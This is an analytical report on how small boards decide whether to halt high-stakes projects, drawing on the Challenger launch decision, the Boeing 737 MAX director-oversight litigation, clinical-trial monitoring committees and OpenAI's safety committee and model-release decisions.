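# How small boards decide whether to halt a high-stakes project under time pressure

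## What a decision to halt involves and which bodies make it

A halt is a decision to stop, delay or withdraw a project that would otherwise go ahead. In spaceflight, medical research and business, a small group usually has the power to make this decision, such as the managers who run a launch, the committee that oversees a drug trial, or the directors of a company. In this report, "board" means any small group with a say in whether a project proceeds. Board members mostly do not build or test what they are judging, so they rely on others for information, often the same people who lead the project and want it to proceed. That information is incomplete, and the board may have only days or hours to act on it.

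AI developers now face decisions of this kind. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

### The five steps

Every halt passes through the same five steps.

1. A warning arises: a person or a test turns up a sign of danger.
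2. The warning reaches the board.
3. The board weighs it against the case for going ahead.
4. The board decides.
5. Staff carry out the decision, and it holds against people who want to reverse it.

If any step fails, the project continues. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the managers who approved the shuttle's last flight in 1986 did not know that the contractor's engineers still opposed it. In that case, the process failed at the second step. OpenAI's board failed at the fifth step in November 2023, when it removed the company's chief executive and he returned within days.

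Because the steps come in series, modest weaknesses compound. If each step works nine times in ten when a halt is warranted, independently of the others, all five work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and making one step perfect raises that only to 66%. Real steps are probably not independent, since a management team that keeps bad news from its board is also likely to resist the board's decisions.

### Who decides and who only recommends

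A company's board of directors, which has legal authority over the company and appoints the chief executive, decides whether to halt a project. But the board may not hear about a particular product in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared 12 AI developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that state which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. Only three provided for oversight by a board-level risk committee, and most left the chief executive wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

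Launch management teams also decide whether to halt, and some of their procedures give every participant a veto. For uncrewed missions that fly on commercial rockets, NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005) requires a final poll about five minutes before launch. Each party polled must answer "Go" before the last phase of the countdown can begin. The launch manager, who runs the poll, then gives the contractor NASA's final "Go".

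Medical research divides the work between two bodies. The one that decides is the ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board. It must approve research on people before the research starts. Under the US federal rule in the eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, it can also suspend or end its approval if researchers depart from the committee's requirements or if the study has led to unexpected serious harm. Marywood University's *Suspension or Termination* states the federal rule that an institution's officials may not approve research that the committee has not approved.

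A data monitoring committee, by contrast, can only advise a trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, on whether to continue, change or stop it. The committee is a small independent group that sees the trial's results as they accumulate. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, leaves the final decision to the sponsor. The monitoring committee can compare patients on the treatment with patients off it, whereas the ethics committee, which can stop the research, generally sees only figures that do not distinguish the two groups.

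Some trials make it awkward for the deciding body to ignore the advice it receives. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a cancer trial in which a surgeon, an oncologist and a statistician monitor the data and advise a separate steering committee, which makes the final decision. If the steering committee departs from their advice, it must notify the ethics committee.

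The newest kind of body is the safety committee of an AI developer. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a four-person panel with authority to halt releases (Fortune, 2025). It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Commitments that the state of Delaware obtained from OpenAI let the committee halt a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). A separate OpenAI body, the Safety Advisory Group, evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership (OpenAI, 2025).

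A board's formal power matters less than it seems if the board never uses it. The default, which is what happens if the board does not decide or cannot agree, differs a good deal among these bodies.

| Body | Power | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Decides | Management goes ahead |
| Launch management team | Decides | No launch |
| Ethics committee | Decides | A new study cannot start; an approved one continues, subject to review |
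| Data monitoring committee | Recommends | The trial continues |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Decides | The release presumably goes ahead |

The last entry is an inference. The Delaware commitments describe a power to step in but do not make the committee's consent a condition of each release.

### Two errors and the burden of proof

A board can either miss a danger, by going ahead with a project it should have stopped, or raise a false alarm, by stopping a project that was safe. With the same evidence, it can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely, so it needs better evidence to reduce both.

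The right balance between acting needlessly and failing to act depends on how much harm each error would do. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) borrows a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending a real case home may kill the patient. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. The resources a response requires also matter. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* points out that when public health measures are based on climate forecasts, more false alarms are acceptable for a cheap step, such as checking that laboratories are ready, than for a large deployment of staff and money.

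When a board places the burden of proof on those who say a project is safe, or on those who say it is not, the usual reason is also that wrongly halting and wrongly continuing have unequal consequences. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 because it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities. That wording places the burden on those who say the model is safe. If the company had required proof that the capabilities existed before slowing work, the same evidence could have supported continuing.

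A board's default is what happens when its members are silent or split. It is easily confused with the burden of proof, which determines what members should conclude when they are in doubt. A launch team may need a "Go" from everyone and still expect anyone who objects during discussion to prove that the rocket will fail. Objectors may then give way before the poll, so the team may be less cautious in practice than on paper.

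### The simplest decision rule

A short formula ties these ideas together. Let B be the benefit of going ahead, L the harm if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. Going ahead brings B and an expected harm of p times L. Stopping brings neither. The board should therefore stop when

pL > B, or equivalently when p > B/L.

If the benefit B is 10 and the harm L is 400, in the same unit, the threshold is 10/400, or 2.5%. At a 1% chance of danger, the expected harm is 4, so going ahead is worth 6 on balance. At 5%, the expected harm is 20, twice the benefit, so the board should halt. This assumes that the benefit arrives even if the danger is real. If disaster would wipe out the benefit too, the threshold falls only slightly, to B/(B + L), or 2.4%.

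Several fields, including law and medicine, use much the same rule to decide whether to act against an uncertain harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand held that liability depends on whether the burden of adequate precautions is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury. For a board, halting the project is the precaution, and the burden is the benefit given up by halting. Doctors use a version of the rule when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes a threshold probability of disease at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating, and above which treatment is the better choice.

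A board that follows this rule may be wrong most of the times it stops something. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. At that threshold, fleeing is still the right policy even though 99 out of 100 flights are false alarms.

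The same holds for the board with the 2.5% threshold. Suppose it faces 100 projects, each with a 3% chance of real danger. Letting them all proceed would bring benefits of 1,000 and, on average, three disasters with a total harm of 1,200. Stopping all 100 is better by 200, although 97 of those halts would be false alarms. One therefore cannot judge such a board by how often the danger it feared was real.

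The threshold also falls as the possible harm grows. Raising L from 400 to 4,000 lowers it to 0.25%. For Price, the central principle of risk management is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price accepts that this is reasonable, but replies that a practical board must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection has little force for AI, where the probabilities of disaster that people put forward are far from tiny. The reply is fair, but the decision still depends heavily on p.

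### Why boards find the rule hard to apply

The people involved often disagree widely about p. NASA's managers told the Challenger inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100, as Price recounts. A board with a threshold between those figures would launch if it accepted the managers' figure and halt if it accepted the engineers'.

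Sometimes a board will not give a numerical estimate of the risk. In March 2026 the managers of Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, voted unanimously to proceed and declined to publish an estimate of the risk to the crew. In *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*, Wattles quotes their chair, John Honeycutt, as saying of such estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". The rocket had flown only once, so there was little data from which to calculate the risk. Honeycutt did say that the chance of the rocket not performing exactly as hoped was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2, but that range is too wide to settle many disagreements about whether to proceed.

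However, a board only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. If the threshold is 2.5% and the experts' estimates run from 5% to 30%, the board can halt even though the experts disagree. The decision is harder when the estimates straddle the threshold, and the burden of proof then decides the outcome.

The harm L raises a different problem, because much of it often falls on outsiders such as the crew, the patients or the public. If the company in the worked example bore only 40 of the 400 units of harm and considered only its own losses, it would halt only when the probability of harm exceeded 25%, ten times the threshold when everyone's losses are counted. Liability of the kind Judge Hand described is one way to make the company take the rest of the harm into account. Another is to change what directors may consider. The Delaware commitments require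 directors of OpenAI's commercial arm to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders. It is hard to say how far a written duty changes the way directors actually weigh a loss.

When a board halts a project, losses such as a missed launch window or lost sales are visible at once, and the board's critics know whom to blame. Even a correct halt can look like a false alarm, because no one sees whether the harm it was meant to prevent would have happened. Apparent false alarms also reduce trust, and the El Niño paper lists loss of confidence and "alert fatigue" among their harms. The simple formula leaves out those harms and a third choice, waiting briefly to learn more.

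### Limits of the comparison

Most of the famous cases are failures. They can show how a step breaks down but not how often, since no one holds an inquiry when a launch is halted. The day before Challenger was lost, its mission management team called off that day's attempt because of high crosswinds. Few people remember this ordinary halt, which worked as intended.

Records are better in medicine, but halts for safety reasons are rare even there. According to the FDA, monitoring committees most often recommend continuing the trial as designed. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* examined 298 suspended trials from 2013 to 2019 and attributed 21 of the suspensions, or 7.5% of those with usable data, to safety. Business strategy alone accounted for more than twice that share. The number of halted projects is therefore a poor measure of how often a board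 has averted harm.

The OpenAI crisis of 2023 should be considered separately because the board removed the chief executive, which is different from stopping a product. A company that delays a model can release it a month later under the same leaders. Dismissing the chief executive puts control of the whole company in dispute, and employees and investors who might have tolerated a delay then have a reason to fight. The episode is therefore good evidence on whether a board's decision can survive resistance, but much weaker evidence on what would have happened if the same directors had asked only for a later release date.

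## How information reaches a board and who controls it

A warning can stop a project only if it reaches the people with the power to stop it. Most company directors do the job part-time. The aircraft maker Boeing had more than 150,000 workers, and its board met at least every two months in the early 2020s, as Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn noted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). Directors in that position know mostly what managers choose to show them.

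Managers shape the information a board receives at several points. The chief executive usually has a large say in the agenda, which determines how much time each topic gets. Staff write the briefing pack and their superiors edit it. Executives often resolve disagreements before the board meets, so directors hear one recommendation and not the disagreement that preceded it. When a director asks to speak to an engineer, a manager may pick the engineer and sit in on the conversation. These practices have innocent purposes, since nobody could direct a large company from raw test logs, but they also let the people who want a project to proceed choose what the board learns about it.

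Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of board meetings at Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. On 99% of the issues, management gave the board a single option, so directors had little to compare it with. The boards asked for more information on 8% of issues and disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5%. Low disagreement may simply mean that the proposals were good, and companies with a large state shareholder may be unusual.

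Directors of Delaware companies have a formal right to inspect the company's books and records without management's permission, for purposes related to their role. This right helps only directors who know what to ask for. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and senior NASA managers did not know about the waivers for the O-ring seals that failed on Challenger.

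### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

An obvious remedy is to appoint tougher directors, but that can make the problem worse. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from the fact that a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. Their model runs in this order:

1. Shareholders choose a board that is more or less independent of the chief executive.
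2. The chief executive, who knows things about the company's options that the board does not, decides whether to share them.
3. The board decides how hard to monitor. If its monitoring succeeds, it effectively chooses the project, and the chief executive loses both his preferred project and the benefits of being in control.
4. If its monitoring fails, the chief executive chooses, with the board's advice. The advice is better if he has shared what he knows.

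Sharing therefore has a price, because an informed board monitors more intensively. A simplified version of the trade-off shows why toughness can backfire. Let A be the value to the chief executive of better advice and C his loss if the board takes over the decision. Let r be the chance that the board takes over if he stays silent, and q the higher chance if he shares. Advice is useful to him only when the board does not take over, so he shares if

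(1 − q)A > (q − r)C.

As an invented example, suppose the board's advice is worth 10 to a chief executive who keeps control, and losing control is a loss of 50 to him. A board that doesn't know the facts takes over 5% of the time. A friendly board that knows them takes over 20% of the time, so sharing them gives the chief executive an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and an added expected loss of 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, and he shares. A tough board that knows the facts takes over 60% of the time. Sharing would then give him a gain of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and a loss of 0.55 × 50 = 27.5, so he withholds them. As a result, the friendly board intervenes in 20% of cases and the tough one in only 5%. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

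*Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) extends the idea to pay. In its model, shareholders who want a chief executive to talk to the board typically choose a friendly board and also grant him a generous block of shares, which makes him less inclined to build an empire. The model predicts friendlier boards where the chief executive starts out knowing much more than the board. The shares are a doubtful remedy in safety decisions because they align him with shareholders, who may also want to proceed when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

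The friendly-board argument assumes that the chief executive wants the board's advice and is the source of its information. Either assumption may fail in a safety dispute. A chief executive who has made up his mind and doesn't want advice tells the board nothing, whether it is friendly or not. In a large company, many engineers may also know about a defect. Even if a friendly board hears the warning, it may do nothing, so more information does not guarantee more halts.

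Empirical studies partly support the theory. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied what happened when American rules in the early 2000s forced many companies to appoint more outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where this was difficult. In *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions*, Schmidt (2015) found that social ties between directors and the chief executive were associated with better stock-market reactions to takeovers when advice was especially valuable, and with worse reactions when the need for monitoring was high.

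By contrast, Armstrong, Core and Guay found in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (2014) that companies became more open with investors after the same rules made their boards more independent. Perhaps independent directors can demand information as well as deter people from offering it. The theory's central claim is about what chief executives withhold from their boards, which none of these studies measured.

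### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, makes directors as well as the chief executive responsible for the flow of information to the board. The directors' duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company. Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In either case, stockholders must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough.

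For two decades, lawsuits accusing directors of failing to monitor their company rarely succeeded. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was the central risk of the business, yet the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level monitoring system and then use it.

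Directors keep wide discretion over how the system is designed, and the duty does not set a level of danger at which they should halt a product.

### What Boeing's directors knew about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Stockholders sued the directors under *Caremark*, and on 7 September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of cases in which independent directors (those with no job at the company or material tie to its management) faced possible personal liability after a product-safety disaster.

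The court ruled on a motion to dismiss, when a judge must accept the stockholders' properly pleaded allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. No trial followed, so the facts below are largely allegations, many of which the directors disputed.

According to the stockholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, and the board did not discuss it on a regular schedule. No rule required managers to bring safety problems to the directors. Managers reported when they saw fit, and the judge described their reports as "one-sided at best and false at worst". The directors did not know that employees at the 737 MAX factory had complained about safety, exhaustion and pressure to meet the production schedule.

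Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The earliest briefing in the court record is a message that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent the board on 5 November. It did not mention the MCAS flight-control system or its lack of a backup for a faulty sensor. The directors' lawyers later argued that investigators first had to recover the wreckage and that these details were only emerging or still unknown (Abrams and Shindel, 2021, *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*). Boeing issued guidance to pilots on 6 November and described MCAS to airlines on 10 November.

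The board held a special meeting about the accident on 23 November. According to the directors, Muilenburg briefed them repeatedly and told them that Boeing's engineers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, considered the aircraft safe to fly. The judge wrote that the board "passively accepted" his assurances and did not press for more. David Calhoun, then the lead director, later told interviewers that the board had considered whether to recommend grounding the fleet. The stockholders called this false because no board minutes recorded such a discussion. Abrams and Shindel answered that missing minutes prove little and that the directors had reasonably relied on technical experts.

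The FAA's assurance was not fully independent of Boeing's, because the FAA delegated much of its oversight to a unit of Boeing's own employees. In December 2018, FAA analysts projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the 737 MAX fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a US House committee made the estimate public a year later. A board deciding whether to ground the fleet needed to see such an estimate, with its assumptions, rather than a statement that the aircraft was safe.

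Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. According to Abrams and Shindel, the directors learned on the evening of 12 March that MCAS might have played a part, and they met the next morning and recommended grounding the aircraft. China and the European Union had already grounded it, and the FAA followed on 13 March. If this timeline is right, the board acted within a day of learning the critical fact. The four months after the Lion Air crash therefore look more like a failure to obtain information than a reluctance to act on it, although the stockholders would say the directors should have sought that information.

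In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the stockholders' counsel, Joel Friedlander, conceded that it would have been very difficult to prove that better oversight would have kept the defect out of the aircraft. He thought it was a stronger argument that one or more directors should have seen the need to ground the fleet after the Lion Air crash, even at massive cost. He also listed what his side still did not know, including what managers had told directors orally and why Boeing had not opened an internal investigation between the crashes.

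Directors who fear a lawsuit may also write less down. In March 2019 a director, Arthur Collins, suggested in an email to Calhoun that the board spend a whole two-day meeting on quality. The judge treated the email as support for the claim that directors knew they should have had a safety system. Abrams and Shindel, arguing from the defendants' side, pointed out that Collins had also written that he did not believe there was a systemic problem. They warned that no director would dare propose improvements if courts read such proposals as confessions.

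The case settled for $237.5 million, about 1% of the more than $20 billion that Boeing attributed to the grounding. Insurers paid all of it, and the directors did not admit fault. One stockholder objected that even $1 million from Muilenburg, who had left with $62 million, would have sent a signal. The judge replied that a trial might have established liability but could not have produced the settlement's reforms.

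Those reforms mostly concerned information. At least three directors needed expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and only independent directors could sit on the board's Aerospace Safety Committee. The chief aerospace safety officer had to report to the full board at least twice a year. Boeing also had to permanently separate the jobs of chair and chief executive and appoint an ombudsperson, a neutral official who would hear confidential concerns from employees doing delegated FAA work. The ombudsperson programme was to last at least five years and the other measures at least four.

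### When the reports arrive and the failure still happens

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet over Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair rivets and had not put them back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. The aircraft landed safely, with minor injuries to eight people.

By then Boeing's directors were receiving a lot of information. Zurn found that they discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting and that the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. They received reports on defective parts from suppliers, repairs, debris left in aircraft, lost tools, poor records and interference with employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. Stockholders sued again, citing 95 pages of warnings from these reports. Zurn dismissed the suit in August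 2026, holding that the reports were at most "yellow flags" about general risks and that *Caremark* does not make directors liable for having the reporting system it requires.

The reports on "stamping", in which workers sign off manufacturing steps, show how a real problem can reach a board without forcing a decision. Managers told the directors that incorrect stamping had remained steady from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The reports also described new training, root-cause analysis and better tracking. Zurn saw this as a risk that management was working on and that did not call for board action. That reading is sensible for deciding whether directors acted in bad faith, but it doesn't address how long the problem could go on before someone should stop the line, which matters most in deciding whether to slow production.

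Production targets had the same ambiguity. In April 2023 managers marked supplier disruption and the planned increase in output as yellow risks and concluded that the target was "proceeding with manageable risk". They sometimes delayed increases when defects or regulators required it. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions, and courts presume that directors make such decisions in good faith. The law therefore gives a board a strong reason to receive reports but much less reason to decide in advance how to respond to them.

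The new system sped up the board's response. The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more the following week, and a factory inspection planned for some of its members took place on 18 January. After the Lion Air crash, the first recorded message to directors had taken a week. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since the 2024 aircraft had landed intact in Boeing's home country. The FAA had also grounded 171 aircraft within hours, before the committee could act.

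### Channels that do not run through the chief executive

A board has four main ways to hear from someone other than top management. The evidence for them is uneven, and little of it concerns decisions to halt a project.

The cheapest way to get safety information to a board without passing it through management is to have a senior safety official report directly to the directors. Boeing's experience shows that a company can set up and maintain such a channel, but not that the channel prevents accidents. If the chief executive can cut the official's pay or edit the official's slides, the direct report is effectively another management briefing. A private session with directors and a rule that only the board can dismiss the official would make the channel more independent.

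Whistleblower channels reach employees further down the company, who see defects such as a missing bolt firsthand. Boeing's "Speak Up" system brought the safety committee at least one specific warning, that workers might have installed fasteners wrongly on a 777-9 wing. In December 2023 the committee also learned that employees had filed fewer reports than the year before. Employees may have seen fewer problems, or they may have trusted the system less. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that American companies whose employees used internal reporting more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The link may not be causal, but it suggests that a board should not take a drop in reports as good news. The stockholders' amended complaint, filed in August 2025, also described retaliation against several whistleblowers,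 but it did not allege that the directors knew of those accounts, so Zurn set them aside.

A third approach is to give the board its own technical knowledge. The Boeing settlement did this through the choice of directors, and one objector wanted a certified pilot among them so that the board would have direct contact with people who fly the aircraft. Expert directors can ask better questions, but they are still part-time and still start from the briefing pack. A small staff that works only for the board could read the underlying test results and talk to engineers between meetings. US law already lets the audit committees of listed companies hire their own advisers at the company's expense. There is little good evidence on permanent technical staff, and the argument for them rests mainly on the finding of Duchin and colleagues that outside directors do badly where information is hard to acquire.

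Outside evaluators have the best experimental support, though it comes from a distant field, pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. So who picks and pays the evaluator matters a good deal, including for the assessors some AI companies now embed among their staff.

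After the blowout, FAA inspectors took less than two months to find 97 alleged breaches of the agency's requirements at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing's directors may already have known about some of these, and inspectors who arrive after an accident know roughly where to look. An evaluator looking for an unknown danger before a release has a harder task.

Executives can reasonably object that direct contact between directors and staff damages trust. If directors question engineers without telling the chief executive, he may treat the board as an opponent and tell it less, as Adams and Ferreira's model implies. Staff who lose an argument may also take it to the directors, who are poorly placed to judge it. Both dangers are greatest when directors contact staff only in a crisis, because the contact then looks like an accusation. They are smaller if the contact is routine,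 and if management receives the same report at the same time and can answer it but not block or edit it.

A direct channel can even make the chief executive more forthcoming. Suppose that in the earlier example the tough board has its own sources and would take control 55% of the time even if he said nothing. Sharing raises that only to 60%, an expected loss to him of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while better advice is still worth 4 to him, so he shares. Silence was better for him before only because he was the board's sole source. This works only if he wants advice and the board's sources are good.

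The other objection is that more channels overwhelm directors, and the door-plug case supports it. The defendants argued that if everything is a red flag, nothing is. Directors with a few hours before a decision cannot read three years of defect reports. Somebody has to filter the material, but it need not be the managers who want to proceed. A board can decide in advance which events must be reported to it immediately, as Boeing tried to do when it set a goal of notifying directors of significant safety incidents within 24 hours where practicable. It can also have its own staff, or an evaluator it has chosen, summarize the rest on one page, listing the unresolved objections, who holds them and what evidence would settle them.

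## The burden of proof in spaceflight launch decisions

Launch teams go further than most boards in deciding beforehand what will stop a project. Long before a countdown, they set written limits on conditions such as wind and temperature and name the people who must certify each part of the vehicle. The most disputed launches have involved dangers with no written limit, and those decisions depended heavily on who had the burden of proof.

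### How a launch decision works

Approval for a space shuttle flight rose through four levels of management, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described them.

1. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready to fly.
2. At Level III, NASA project managers, each responsible for an element such as the booster rockets, reviewed the contractors' certificates.
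3. At Level II, the shuttle programme manager reviewed the whole vehicle.
4. At Level I, about two weeks before launch, NASA's head of spaceflight chaired a Flight Readiness Review with senior managers and contractors.

A mission management team was responsible from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the vehicle after landing. It met the day before launch to close unfinished work and hear about new problems.

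The process stopped if a certificate was missing, so the default was no launch. But managers at each level saw mainly what the level below had chosen to certify. The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick but did not mention the problems with the booster seals that later failed.

NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) records a "go" on 12 March for a launch attempt on 1 April, provided teams finished the remaining work. The last check is the countdown poll, in which any station can answer "no go". This veto helps only if someone at a polled station knows about the danger and is willing to raise it.

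Launch commit criteria are written limits that the team agrees on in advance. If a reading breaks a hard limit, the team stops the countdown unless a manager formally waives the limit. Nobody has to argue that an accident is likely, so the burden of proof falls on the people who want to launch. An advisory limit only requires managers to discuss the problem. Where no limit exists, someone who wants to stop has to persuade colleagues, often late and with incomplete data. When the decision is a judgment call, the burden of proof can shift during the discussion.

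### The night before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. From December 1982, NASA classed the seals as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the vehicle.

In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a backup O-ring, NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights. A constraint blocks a launch until engineers resolve the problem or a manager grants a waiver. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived this one for six flights in a row. Neither Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, nor Jesse Moore, who chaired the top-level review, knew about the constraint or the waivers. The booster project had also stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly,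 so the anomaly-tracking system never alerted Aldrich to it.

After calling off the launch planned for 27 January 1986, managers asked everyone shortly after noon that day whether they could support another attempt at 9:38 the next morning. Nobody raised a concern about the boosters. At 2:00 p.m. the mission management team heard that temperatures would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −5°C) for about 11 hours. Members discussed water drains, emergency showers and fire suppression, decided to continue, and agreed to call if problems arose.

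At about 2:30 p.m. a Thiokol manager in Utah, Robert Ebeling, gathered engineers who worried that the forecast temperature was far below any they had data for. He telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald asked the engineers for a recommendation and said that they, not programme management, should make the decision.

The first conference call began at 5:45 p.m. Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon, but the line was poor. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed an answer. Lovingood suggested alerting Aldrich, and at about 6:30 he told Reinartz that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Reinartz informed Marshall's director, William Lucas, but did not tell Aldrich. He later confirmed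 to the Commission that it was his decision not to take the matter higher.

At 8:45 p.m., 34 people at three sites joined a second call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold would make the rings harder, more like a brick than a sponge, and slower to close the gap. The worst soot leak past a ring had occurred a year earlier on the coldest flight, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Someone replied that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F.

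Mulloy rejected the reasoning. He said that no launch criterion covered joint temperature, that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing criteria, and that a 53°F limit might prevent any launch until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, said he could not recommend a launch. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

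The private discussion began at about 10:30 p.m. and lasted half an hour. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision among themselves.

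At about 11:00 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. The managers reasoned that the main ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second ring would seal if the first failed. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed. Nobody answered, although McDonald sat across from him and had argued for a delay during the break. In his testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Reinartz relied heavily on that silence.

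Written limits influenced which problems people raised next. High seas were keeping the booster recovery ships away from the splashdown area, which broke an advisory limit. Mulloy called Aldrich about this at about 11:30 p.m., mainly because he feared losing parachutes and nose sections. He did not mention the O-rings, because he saw no violation of the launch criteria and thought the issue had been resolved at his level. The next morning an ice crew measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right booster. The crew did not report the reading because no criterion covered surface temperature.

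Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas about the dispute at 5:00 a.m., but Lucas was outside the chain that decided on launches. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, compared this to reporting a fire to the mayor instead of the fire department.

At 9:00 a.m., the mission management team heard a separate warning from Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell had seen thick ice on the launch tower and feared that pieces might hit the vehicle. Its representatives said they could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. They believed they had withheld their support, but Aldrich took the statement as a reservation that fell short of "no go". Challenger launched at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster, and the ice played no part in the accident.

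### How the engineers came to have to prove danger

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly described the same reversal, as did Rockwell's vice president of engineering, who said that NASA normally asked his company to prove a launch was safe. The Commission agreed that, on the ice issue, NASA appeared to require proof that launching was unsafe.

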